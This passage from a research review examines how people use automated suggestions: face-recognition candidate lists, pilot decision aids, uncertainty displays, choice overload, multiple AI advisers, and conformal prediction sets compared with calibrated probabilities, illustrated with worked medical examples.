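White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people check candidate lists for passport fraud. Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced the least similar candidate with a photograph of the applicant, typically taken six to ten years earlier. They arranged the eight in random order, and participants had 18 seconds per list to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there.

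| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the students and ordinary passport staff, but would have caught no fraud. White and colleagues report comparable error rates for lists with and without the applicant. These two groups therefore picked a stranger from roughly half of the lists that contained only strangers.

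The specialists' error rate was 25 percentage points lower than the students' when the applicant was absent, and they found the applicant 18 points more often when present. They wrongly answered "not there" about as often as the others, so their advantage came from picking fewer wrong faces. With only seven specialists, the study can't show whether training or natural ability made the difference. Experience alone did not seem to help, because accuracy was unrelated to years of service. Individual passport officers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%.

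Real candidate lists contain a match far less often than those in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If staff picked a stranger from 10% of the lists without a match, they would raise about 40 false alarms in 400 applications and catch at most one fraud. Staff who learn that matches are rare may pick someone less often, but White and colleagues expect that they would then miss more real matches.

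### Longer lists and closer look-alikes

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led both novices and experienced reviewers to make more false alarms and fewer correct matches than shorter lists did. Both groups were also slower and less confident with the longer lists. Correct answers tended to come quickly, while people whose search failed seem to have guessed.

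In Dror and Wertheim's study, by contrast, quick comparisons had more errors. The results are compatible because the studies timed different things. An examiner who glances at one pair of prints can overlook a match, but a reviewer who is still searching a long list has probably not found one.

Police sometimes use even longer lists. In the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested, the examiner chose the ninth candidate from a Michigan State Police list of 243, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

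A short list can also be hard to judge if everyone on it looks like the person police want. The larger the database, the more likely it is to contain a close look-alike. Argueta and colleagues tested how this affects witnesses, who may see the software's top candidate in a police line-up. Participants studied a target face, then looked at six photographs. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced the target with the most similar stranger from a collection of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. With larger collections, participants were more likely to pick the stranger and more confident when they did. The study used only eight target faces, all of African-American men, so the size of the effect may differ for other faces.

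Better software does not remove this difficulty. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including pairs of strangers that commercial algorithms would accept as the same person. The reviewers caught some of these errors, but fewer of those that would pass a stricter threshold. Their success also depended on which of four algorithms had made the error, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Argueta and colleagues describe a similar result by Clothier and colleagues. A more accurate algorithm gave examiners lists with more confusable strangers, and the examiners did worse whether or not the target was on the list.

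A stricter cut-off can have the same effect on a prediction set. If it removes "truck" from a set that also contains two breeds of terrier, the set is shorter but the choice is hardly easier, because nobody would have chosen "truck". The number of labels is therefore an incomplete measure of ambiguity.

### Hiding the scores and shuffling the list

Hiding the order and scores can prevent them from influencing examiners. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police are considering removing the scores and shuffling the list, but they want more research first. They point out that if 95% of the matches are in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them.

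A ranking that accurate is also useful, and shuffling the list removes it. In a second experiment, Dror and Wertheim shuffled some lists without telling the examiners, which raised the odds of missing a match by about half. Shuffling also lowered the matches' scores on average, which may have contributed to the misses. In a third experiment, shuffling had no clear effect on misses. Examiners who know that a list is in random order might check it more evenly, but neither experiment tested this.

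Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effect of scores on 149 people without professional training. Participants compared a robber's face with three candidates, none of whom was the robber, and could answer "none of them". The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate with the highest score as more similar to the robber (4.2) than those with the middle (3.6) and lowest scores (3.2). But the scores did not affect whom they chose, and each candidate received about a third of the choices.

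More worryingly, 74% of participants picked one of the three innocent people, although the candidates did not look much like the robber. Most participants did badly on an attention check, so professionals might be more careful. Still, the result is consistent with White and colleagues' finding that people often choose someone when the right person is not on the list.

Official guidance in the United States leaves the question of ranking open. DHS, DOJ and OSTP's *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), a joint publication of the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House science office, advises police to consider unranked lists and to weigh whether operators should see similarity scores by default. Its advice on other points is firmer:

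- Police should review all the top candidates before focusing on one.
- The software should apply a minimum similarity score and return nobody if no candidate reaches it, except in emergencies such as a threat to life.
- Police should treat a candidate only as a lead, and never as the sole grounds for an arrest.

The Justice Department now marks the document as archived. Argueta and colleagues report that a law took effect in Indiana in 2026 that bars police from putting a suspect found by face recognition in a line-up unless they have other evidence. The law addresses the danger that a witness will confirm a look-alike found by the software.

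Software could also warn the examiner when the right person is probably missing from the database. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) uses the fact that a database often holds several photographs of the same person. If the top candidate is the person in the search image, that candidate's other photographs should rank high too. If they are scattered far down the list, the top match may be a chance resemblance. The method trains a classifier on these ranks to predict whether the person is in the database.

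### Searching for a person and choosing a category

These findings apply only partly to prediction sets, because the answer is a person instead of a category. In the forced-choice experiment, the sixteen kinds of object included the right answer for every photograph, but a police database may not contain the right person. A designer could add "not in the database" as a label and calibrate on past searches. However, police often never learn the true answer to an unsuccessful search, and the share of people in the database may differ between burglary and passport fraud cases. Forced choice made participants more accurate with photographs of objects, but here it would produce a false match in every search for someone outside the database.

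A false match is also more harmful than a miss, because it can send an innocent person to jail. Suppose it is 20 times as bad. If a candidate has probability p of being the right person, naming that candidate has an expected harm of 20 × (1 − p), and naming nobody has an expected harm of p, so the examiner should name the candidate only if p is above 20/21, or about 95%. An examiner trying to give as many correct answers as possible would name far more people.

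The fingerprint examiners' results are consistent with this kind of caution. They missed more than a quarter of the matches but wrongly identified fewer than one in a thousand of the other prints. The rate of wrong identifications may be higher in real searches, because the lists came from a database of only about 3,000 people and so probably contained few close look-alikes. Gibb and Riemen point out that misses can also harm people, since an offender whom the examiner overlooks may commit further crimes.

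## Human-factors experiments on alternatives and displayed uncertainty

A ranked list of faces with scores shows an examiner the top match, some alternatives and some indication of the software's uncertainty. Most displays in the labelling experiments also combined these three things, so it is hard to tell which of them changed people's answers. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested them more separately, often on pilots or on people making everyday decisions.

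### A suggested route before the pilot has studied the storm

Airline crews often have to change route in flight to avoid a storm. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four such problems on a computer map. Ten pilots used each version of the system:

- **Sketching:** the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
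- **On request:** the pilot could also ask for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain.
- **Automatic:** the computer showed such a route at the start, and the pilot could still ask for others or sketch one.

The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten took the computer's route or, in the second and fourth problems, passed the storm on the same side as that route. Pilots who could only sketch never saw the computer's route.

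| Problem | The computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | The faster side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Slightly faster, but less cautious | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The first problem gives the clearest evidence that a suggestion changes what people choose. Pilots who sketched a route had to zoom in and pick each leg, so they saw how close the shortest path came to the storm. Some then considered that the forecast might be wrong, and six of the ten chose a path farther away. Most pilots who were given a computer's route checked it on the national map, where it looked fine.

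In the second problem, the computer's help was useful. Four of the pilots who could only sketch went south, where headwinds increased fuel use by about 3% and added eight minutes to the flight. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map.

The researchers chose the third problem because the computer would get it wrong. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested flying between two storms that could merge. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an early report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

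Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the storm, more than in either other group, so they were not accepting the computer's suggestion blindly. But several judged the alternative more harshly than the suggestion. They rejected the western route solely because they noticed moderate turbulence on its last third, then fell back on the computer's poor eastern route without questioning the forecast there. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

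Pilots sometimes chose poor routes even when they had to plan the routes themselves. One who could only sketch routes chose the same poor route, one leg at a time. Another flew east around the entire storm, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, added 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that an early suggestion affects both how people assess the situation and how they compare solutions. They write that a poor suggestion can strongly influence people to make a poor decision.

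As a remedy, Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route on each side of the storm and let the pilot compare them. The top two routes overall might both pass north of the storm, a few miles apart. They did not test the idea, but they expect the comparison to make pilots look at the weather more closely. They also warn that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

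### Describing the problem or ordering an action

Displays also differ in how much of the decision they leave to the pilot. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested this with aircraft icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses, and a pilot may have only seconds to react. In a simulator, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* that showed what to do.

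Both status and command displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop in performance was larger with command displays, especially in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays unless the system is perfectly reliable. A pilot who reads "tail ice" can still compare that with how the aircraft is handling, but a command to change the flaps gives her less to check.

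The result supports prediction sets only indirectly. Each display was based on a single account of the problem, so the experiment compared showing a diagnosis with showing an instruction and did not test showing several diagnoses. For example, it supports showing a doctor "eczema" instead of "prescribe a steroid cream", but it does not show whether adding "psoriasis" would help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the effect of showing people an AI model's top two answers on 122 items where the model had low confidence. On the 46 items the model got right, seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The paper calls this overreliance because people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. Unlike the pilots with a faulty display, however,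 they did not become less accurate on those items.

### What a probability adds to a forecast

Weather forecasters have long worried that the public would misunderstand numerical uncertainty. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested this concern in three experiments in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. Participants played road maintenance managers who decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $6,000 penalty, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

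Participants deciding whether to salt roads saw a forecast low temperature, and some also saw an estimate of its uncertainty. Those with the estimate made better decisions, salting more often when they should and less often when they shouldn't. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and the uncertainty estimate reduced this effect. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but advice combined with the uncertainty estimate gave the best results.

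A range of temperatures would tell the manager less than a probability does. In this invented example, forecast errors follow a bell curve and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true low:

| Forecast low | 90% range | Chance of freezing | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | −1 to 7°C | 11% | Don't salt |
| 2°C | −2 to 6°C | 21% | Salt |

Both ranges include freezing temperatures, so the manager would have to know the shape of the curve and do the calculation herself to see that only the second forecast justifies the cost of salting. If she treated every temperature in a range as equally likely, she would put the chance of freezing at 12.5% on the first night and 25% on the second, which happens to lead to the right decisions here. But if she salted whenever freezing was possible, she would salt on both nights.

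People can also misread what a range refers to. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, found that some people who saw a temperature range drawn as a bar mistook its ends for the day's high and low, instead of the possible values of a single temperature. They therefore thought the forecast was definite. A patient shown "eczema, psoriasis" might similarly think she has both conditions, when the labels are alternative diagnoses for one condition.

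*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared several displays by having participants decide when to leave for a bus, with higher earnings for good decisions. Some participants saw only a predicted arrival time, some read a statement of its uncertainty, and others saw a plot of the whole distribution. One of these plots, the *quantile dotplot*, shows the possible arrival times as equally likely dots. If 5 of 50 dots fall before a passenger would reach the stop, she has a 10% chance of missing the bus.

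With 50 dots, participants earned 97% of what the best possible decisions would have earned, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance that the bus would have arrived by each minute worked almost as well. Both did better than text, whose usefulness depended on which probability the designer stated. The dots let each passenger apply her own limit, while a statement about the 85% level is not much use to a passenger who has a flight to catch and can accept only a 1% risk.

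A prediction set has a similar limitation, because its designer chooses one coverage level for everybody. But bus arrival times fall in order on a line, so people can see the chance of missing the bus by glancing at the dots. Diagnoses have no such order, and a picture of a thousand labels would be much harder to read. The bus result is a reason to test showing probabilities alongside labels, but it doesn't show how well they would work.

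### Slower choices and choice overload

A longer list can make people slower, less accurate or less satisfied, and these effects need not occur together. *Hick's law*, named after the psychologist William Edmund Hick, describes the effect on speed. In experiments from the 1950s, people pressed a different key for each of several lights. With n equally likely lights, the average reaction time was roughly

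**time = a + b × log₂(n + 1)**

where a and b depend on the person and the task. Going from one light to three adds the same amount of time as going from three to seven, so each further option costs less than the last.

The law describes practised responses, where people already know which key goes with each light. Someone reading an unfamiliar list in no particular order has to check the labels one by one, so reading time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. The law also applies to people who nearly always respond correctly, so it does not predict whether a longer list leads to more errors.

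Most research on dissatisfaction studies shopping. *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000) describes an experiment in which a shop set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. About 3% of the customers who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Psychologists call such effects *choice overload* and measure them by whether people put off choosing, regret their choice or feel less satisfied with it.

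Later experiments often failed to find that larger assortments put people off. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger assortment was almost zero (d = 0.02), but the results varied widely. Larger assortments seemed to put people off in some experiments and attract them in others.

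Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, examined when overload appears, using 99 comparisons with 7,202 participants. They found that it was more likely under four conditions:

- The options are hard to compare, for example because none is clearly the best.
- The task itself is difficult, for example because time is short.
- People do not know beforehand what they want.
- They intend to make a choice and not just to browse.

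Nearly all of this research concerns preferences, such as which jam to buy, that have no correct answer. A customer offered more jams may find one she likes better, but she can also buy none. Someone labelling a photograph has to answer, and an extra label can give them a chance of being right when they would otherwise certainly be wrong. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy in labelling, since Babbar and colleagues' participants preferred sets that did not make them more accurate.

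The first three conditions probably matter for labelling too, although this is only an inference by analogy. Similar labels, like look-alike faces, are harder to choose between, and a specialist who already knows the differences should cope better than a novice. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used choice-overload research to justify their assumption that removing wrong labels from a set never makes people less accurate. An average effect of zero on shoppers' choices is weak support for such a general rule. The researchers' own data on accuracy with sets of different lengths are better evidence.

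### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether asking several AI models the same question helps people. They recruited 260 participants online in Japan. Each participant answered 50 yes-or-no questions of one type: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each question, participants first answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and gave a final answer.

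The advisers were simple classifiers from the same family. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, and a language model wrote short explanations of their predictions. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

Three advisers led to more accurate final answers than one on two of the tasks. With three advisers rather than one, average accuracy on the income questions was 73.7% rather than 70.6%, and median accuracy on the dating questions was 68% rather than 64%. The number of advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending questions. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task, though accuracy on the dating questions was somewhat higher with five (p = 0.064). With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

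The gain from three advisers is small compared with what a majority vote could achieve if the advisers made their errors independently. With advisers who are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three would then be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. These advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors, and a vote among them would have gained less.

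The way the advisers split affected participants strongly. The table shows how often participants with five advisers changed their answer when the majority disagreed with them:

| Split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Agreement among advisers made participants more willing to give up right answers as well as wrong ones. On the income questions with three advisers, participants who were wrong adopted a correct majority answer 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% when it was split. Those who were right when the majority was wrong kept their answer 21% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60% when it was split.

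Tsuchiya and Baba think that five advisers did no better because close splits confused people. Participants' accuracy improved on all three tasks after a 2-to-1 split, but did not clearly improve on any of them after a 3-to-2 split. If the advisers' errors were independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the two splits would carry the same information, because opposing votes cancel out. The majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. The difference therefore fits the idea that five opinions are harder to use than three. But the advisers' errors were not independent, and 3-to-2 splits may have occurred on harder cases.

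The experiment concerns the number of opinions rather than labels. There are only two possible answers, so even five advisers can suggest at most two. How the advisers split gives a rough idea of how likely each answer is, which a plain set of labels does not. Participants also had to read every adviser's explanation and answer a question about it, so five advisers took more effort than a list of five labels would.

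### One analysis, three or nine

Researchers can often analyse the same data in several defensible ways and get different results, but an AI agent usually shows only one analysis. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing people more than one analysis. The 48 participants knew some statistics. The study used two questions: whether having children affects how often married people have affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with estimates ranging from negative to positive.

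Participants stated their belief before and after seeing the analyses for each question. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and several for the other. The single analysis was always the one with the lowest or highest estimate, and the larger set was either all nine analyses or just those with the lowest, middle and highest estimates.

The researchers measured how far participants moved towards an estimate with the *weight of advice*:

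**weight = (final belief − first belief) / (estimate shown − first belief)**

Someone who starts at 0, sees an estimate of 10 and ends at 6 has given that estimate a weight of 0.6. Participants who saw several analyses gave extreme estimates a weight about 0.28 lower, a large effect (−0.63 in standardised units). Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine estimates. They spent over two minutes longer on the results and found the task more demanding. The extra time was far longer than the fractions of a second in Hick's experiments because participants had to understand each analysis, not just pick a key.

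Going from three analyses to nine seemed to add less. The weight on extreme estimates fell by a further 0.20 standardised units, but the plausible values ranged from a drop of 0.74 to a rise of 0.34. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns and suggest a small sample as a compromise. The evidence for this is weak, because they had not planned the comparison in advance and the data are compatible with either no benefit or a large benefit from the six extra analyses.

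The design also favored showing three analyses. The three always included the middle estimate, which the researchers used as the standard for judging people's final beliefs. Three analyses picked at random might all have pointed in the same direction. The single analysis was always an extreme one. If it had been the middle one, participants who relied on it heavily would have ended up close to that standard.

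When shown the alternatives, some participants became less certain, some settled on the middle estimate, and others looked for the one correct analysis. One participant chose the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, which is a risk whenever a display includes alternatives that support different beliefs.

Few participants would have thought of the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model to change. One participant said they would probably try a different approach but were not sure which one.

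## Sets or probabilities: what information a good decision needs

Most of the experiments described so far measured accuracy. A doctor who reads a chest X-ray must also choose a treatment, and the best choice depends on how likely each disease is and how much harm each mistake would do. A prediction set gives her neither figure, so some researchers argue that a system should show probabilities instead. Others have proved that a set can contain all the information a cautious person needs, if it is designed for the decision she faces.

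### Two patients with the same set

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, score four responses to a chest X-ray from 0 to 10, depending on what the patient turns out to have:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
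| Lung opacity (a cloudy area with another cause) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a classifier gives one patient a 90% chance of pneumonia, 8% of COVID-19 and 2% of being healthy. This is a clear case. For another patient, a close case, the figures are 50%, 48% and 2%. If the system shows every label with a probability of at least 5%, both patients get the same set, pneumonia and COVID-19. The average scores, though, favour different responses:

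| Response | Clear case | Close case |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Antibiotics | 9.28 | 6.48 |
| Quarantine | 3.54 | 6.34 |
| More tests | 7.02 | 7.42 |

A doctor who wants the best average result should give antibiotics in the clear case and order tests in the close one, but she can't tell from the set which case she has. If only the two diseases are possible, antibiotics are best when the chance of pneumonia is above 62.5%, quarantine is best below 33%, and tests are best in between. These limits depend on the scores. If tests scored one point less for both diseases, she would never have a reason to prefer them.

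She may also have evidence of her own, but a set alone gives her no odds to update. Suppose the patient has a symptom four times as common with COVID-19 as with pneumonia, and that among patients with the same disease, the symptom is unrelated to the classifier's output. With the probabilities, she can calculate that the odds of pneumonia against COVID-19 fall from about 11:1 to about 3:1 in the clear case, so antibiotics are still best. In the close case, they fall from about 1:1 to about 1:4, and quarantine becomes best.

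Probabilities are a good basis for such decisions if they are *calibrated*, meaning that among all patients given the same forecast, each disease occurs as often as forecast. Kiyani and colleagues cite an older result that a person who relies only on a calibrated forecast gets the best average outcome by acting as if it were exactly right.

A reader of Jessica Hullman's second blog post on conformal prediction gives an example from probation. One offender has a 10% chance of committing a violent crime and an 80% chance of committing a non-violent one, while another has chances of 20% and 5%. If a violent crime is five times as bad as a non-violent one, the first offender is the greater risk, scoring 1.3 (5 × 0.1 + 0.8) against 1.05. If it is ten times as bad, the second offender is the greater risk, scoring 2.05 against 1.8. Officials who disagree about how much worse a violent crime is could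 use the same probabilities, but they could not calculate these scores from a list of likely crimes.

The stated coverage is an average over cases, so it doesn't provide the missing figures. Another reader of the post accepts that an average may be good enough for many similar predictions with similar stakes, but not when one decision matters far more than the rest.

### When there are only two labels

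With two labels, such as benign and malignant, a non-empty set contains either one label or both, so it shows only whether the classifier is sure and, if so, of which label. A reader of *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* still considers this better than a plain yes-or-no answer, because "too close to call" prompts the person to think more carefully about those cases.

How much information a set leaves out depends on its cut-off. If a label needs a probability of at least 20% to be included, a skin lesion with a 21% chance of being malignant gets the same set as one with a 79% chance. If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 1/20, or 5%. Lesions with a 1% chance and a 15% chance would both get the set "benign", although only the second warrants a biopsy.

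The designer could solve this by lowering the cut-off for "malignant" to 5%. The set would then separate the two groups exactly, but only for people who weigh the harms this way. A patient who is more afraid of surgery would need a different cut-off but could use the same probability.

Another reader of the post worries that people will trust singletons too much, since the coverage guarantee does not apply to them separately. Hullman replies that a designer could withhold singletons and other very small sets. In a task with two labels, this would leave only the set containing both, which does not show which is more likely. In tasks with more labels, it could remove the most useful sets, because participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues gained most from singletons.

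### Can people rely on the probabilities?

Classifiers are often overconfident. If the 90% in the clear case should have been 60%, ordering tests would have been better than giving antibiotics. A designer can correct the probabilities with held-out labelled cases, as she would to calibrate a set, but the correction gets harder as the number of labels grows.

To check full calibration, she would have to group the cases that received the same forecast for every label. With probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts for two labels, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Most groups would contain few cases or none. Conformal prediction needs only one cut-off, and its guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the probabilities are. In their experiments, Kiyani and colleagues use a more practical standard than full calibration, called decision calibration, which concerns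 how accurate the forecasts are for choosing an action.

Probabilities that have to add up to 100% can also mislead when none of the labels is right. A reader of Hullman's second post imagines a classifier that gives a picture an 80% chance of being a cat, 19% a dog and 1% a human. Three separate classifiers, one for each label, might give 8%, 1.9% and 0.1%. The proportions are the same, but these figures add up to only 10%, so the picture is probably something else. The single classifier's probabilities hide this, and so would a 99% set of "cat" and "dog".

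People may also give the numbers too much weight, as Tschandl and colleagues' participants did when the probabilities favoured a wrong diagnosis. A set might not have protected them, because it depends on the same classifier and could have left out the right diagnosis.

Hullman herself argues that sets may lead a hurried doctor to consider a disease she would otherwise have overlooked. A set could do this even with somewhat lower coverage than promised. She was responding to Ben Recht, a computer scientist who argues that uncertainty matters little when people can correct their mistakes later. A doctor who gives antibiotics for what turns out to be COVID-19 can change the treatment, but by then the patient may have infected others. As one reader of the post points out, the options that remain after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than those available at the start.

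### A set built for a cautious decision

Kiyani and colleagues consider a doctor who wants a result she can count on, even if the average is somewhat lower. For each patient, she needs a response and a guaranteed score that together satisfy

**P(actual score ≥ guaranteed score) ≥ 1 − alpha**

The probability, like coverage, is an average over patients. She wants to meet this condition in the way that gives the highest average guaranteed score. In finance, the score that an action reaches with a chosen probability is called its *value at risk*.

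If the doctor knows only the set and its coverage, she should use the *max-min rule*, which chooses the response whose worst score within the set is highest. For pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst scores are 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for tests, so she orders tests. She gets at least 7 whenever the set contains the true condition. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for alpha below 0.5, no other rule that uses only the set has a better worst case over all the populations in which the coverage holds.

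One would expect her to do better if she knew the exact probabilities, since the set leaves so much out. They prove that she would not, provided the designer chooses the sets well. The argument has three steps:

1. Start with the best response and guaranteed score for each patient, worked out with full knowledge of the probabilities.
2. Put into the patient's set every condition for which that response achieves at least the guaranteed score. The set contains the true condition exactly when the doctor gets what she was guaranteed, so its coverage is at least 1 − alpha.
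3. Apply the max-min rule to this set. The original response never scores below the guaranteed score within it, so the rule finds a response that is at least as good. On average it cannot beat the starting point, which was already the best possible.

The two patients show how such sets differ from ordinary ones. The table gives the highest score the doctor can guarantee each of them at different levels of coverage:

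| Patient | Coverage | Guaranteed score | Response | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 90% | 10 | Antibiotics | Pneumonia |
| | 98% | 7 | More tests | Pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity |
| | 100% | 4 | More tests | All four |
| Close case | 50% | 10 | Antibiotics | Pneumonia |
| | 98% | 7 | More tests | Pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity |
| | 100% | 4 | More tests | All four |

Suppose half of all patients are clear cases and half are close ones, and the target coverage is 94%. If each patient must have at least 94% coverage, the doctor orders tests for everyone and can guarantee a score of only 7. But she could accept 90% for the clear cases and 98% for the close ones, which also averages 94%. She can then guarantee 10 for the clear cases and 7 for the close ones, an average of 8.5.

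Unlike the ordinary set, these sets distinguish the two patients. They also don't follow the classifier's ranking. The larger set contains lung opacity, which has a probability of zero here, because tests would be the right response to it. It leaves out "healthy", which has a probability of 2%, because tests would score only 4 for a healthy patient.

The practical method, Risk-Averse Calibration, chooses each patient's coverage to maximize the guaranteed score plus a weight times the coverage. It uses labelled cases to find the lowest weight that reaches the target. Poor probability estimates from the classifier lower the scores that the doctor can expect, but the guarantee still holds for new cases from the same source.

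The theorem is weaker support for showing sets to people than it may seem. The designer has to know the scores and alpha in advance, and a doctor with different priorities would need different sets. Once the system has this information, it could display the recommended response and its guaranteed score instead of a set. The calculation also doesn't use the doctor's own evidence. The result applies only to sets built for the decision, so it doesn't show that the usual conformal sets keep all the information the decision needs.

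Kiyani and colleagues tested Risk-Averse Calibration on a public collection of chest X-rays, without any human participants. They compared it with choosing the response that had the highest average score according to calibrated probabilities. That approach did best on average, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this to below 10% at an alpha of 0.02, and the average score fell by less than 5%. In a similar test on film recommendations, with an alpha of 0.05, the share of disliked films that the system recommended fell by 75%, but the average score also fell by 15%.

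The scores are partly responsible for sending home most COVID-19 patients. If a patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, tests have a higher average score than no action only when the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%. Anyone who thinks it reckless to send home a patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19 should give a worse score to sending home someone who has it. A doctor who acts on probabilities would then become more cautious too.

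### When the true label is outside the set

The max-min rule doesn't account for what happens when the set misses the true label. This makes sense for a doctor who only wants a score she can reach in, say, 95% of cases, because that goal doesn't depend on how bad the other 5% are. But if those cases include deaths, she may care about them a lot.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, look for the response with the lowest average loss when the doctor knows only the set and its coverage. The worst possibility is that the true label is always the most harmful one in the set, except in a share alpha of cases, when it is the most harmful one outside. The worst average loss of a response is therefore

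**worst loss inside + alpha × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)**

If the worst loss outside the set is no higher than the worst loss inside it, the second part is zero. When alpha is zero, this becomes the max-min rule.

The two rules can lead to different actions for a patient whose set contains only "healthy". Wang and Dobriban turn the earlier scores into losses by subtracting them from 10, then multiply the losses for the more serious mistakes by ten. Taking no action has a loss of 0 if the patient is healthy and up to 100 if not, so its worst average loss is 100 × alpha. Ordering tests has a loss of 6 if the patient is healthy and at most 3 if not, so its worst average loss is 6. At an alpha of 0.05, the worst average loss for no action is 5, so the doctor should take no action. At 0.10 it is 10, so the doctor should order tests, even though the only label in the set is "healthy".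 Under the max-min rule, the doctor would take no action in both cases.

Ordering tests may be too cautious, because the rule assumes the whole 10% could fall on the most harmful disease. If a calibrated classifier put the chance of any disease at 1%, the doctor could safely send the patient home. The rule also assumes the coverage holds for each patient, which no method can generally guarantee. Wang and Dobriban use the rule with average coverage and rely on experiments to show that it still helps.

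With the original losses, the new method and Risk-Averse Calibration performed similarly on the X-rays. The new method had a slightly higher average loss but made fewer critical mistakes, in which a serious condition gets the worst possible response. With the larger losses, Risk-Averse Calibration's average loss rose sharply as alpha grew, while the new method's stayed stable and its critical mistakes almost disappeared. Even then, the new method only came close to the average loss of acting on calibrated probabilities.

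### When the treatment changes the outcome

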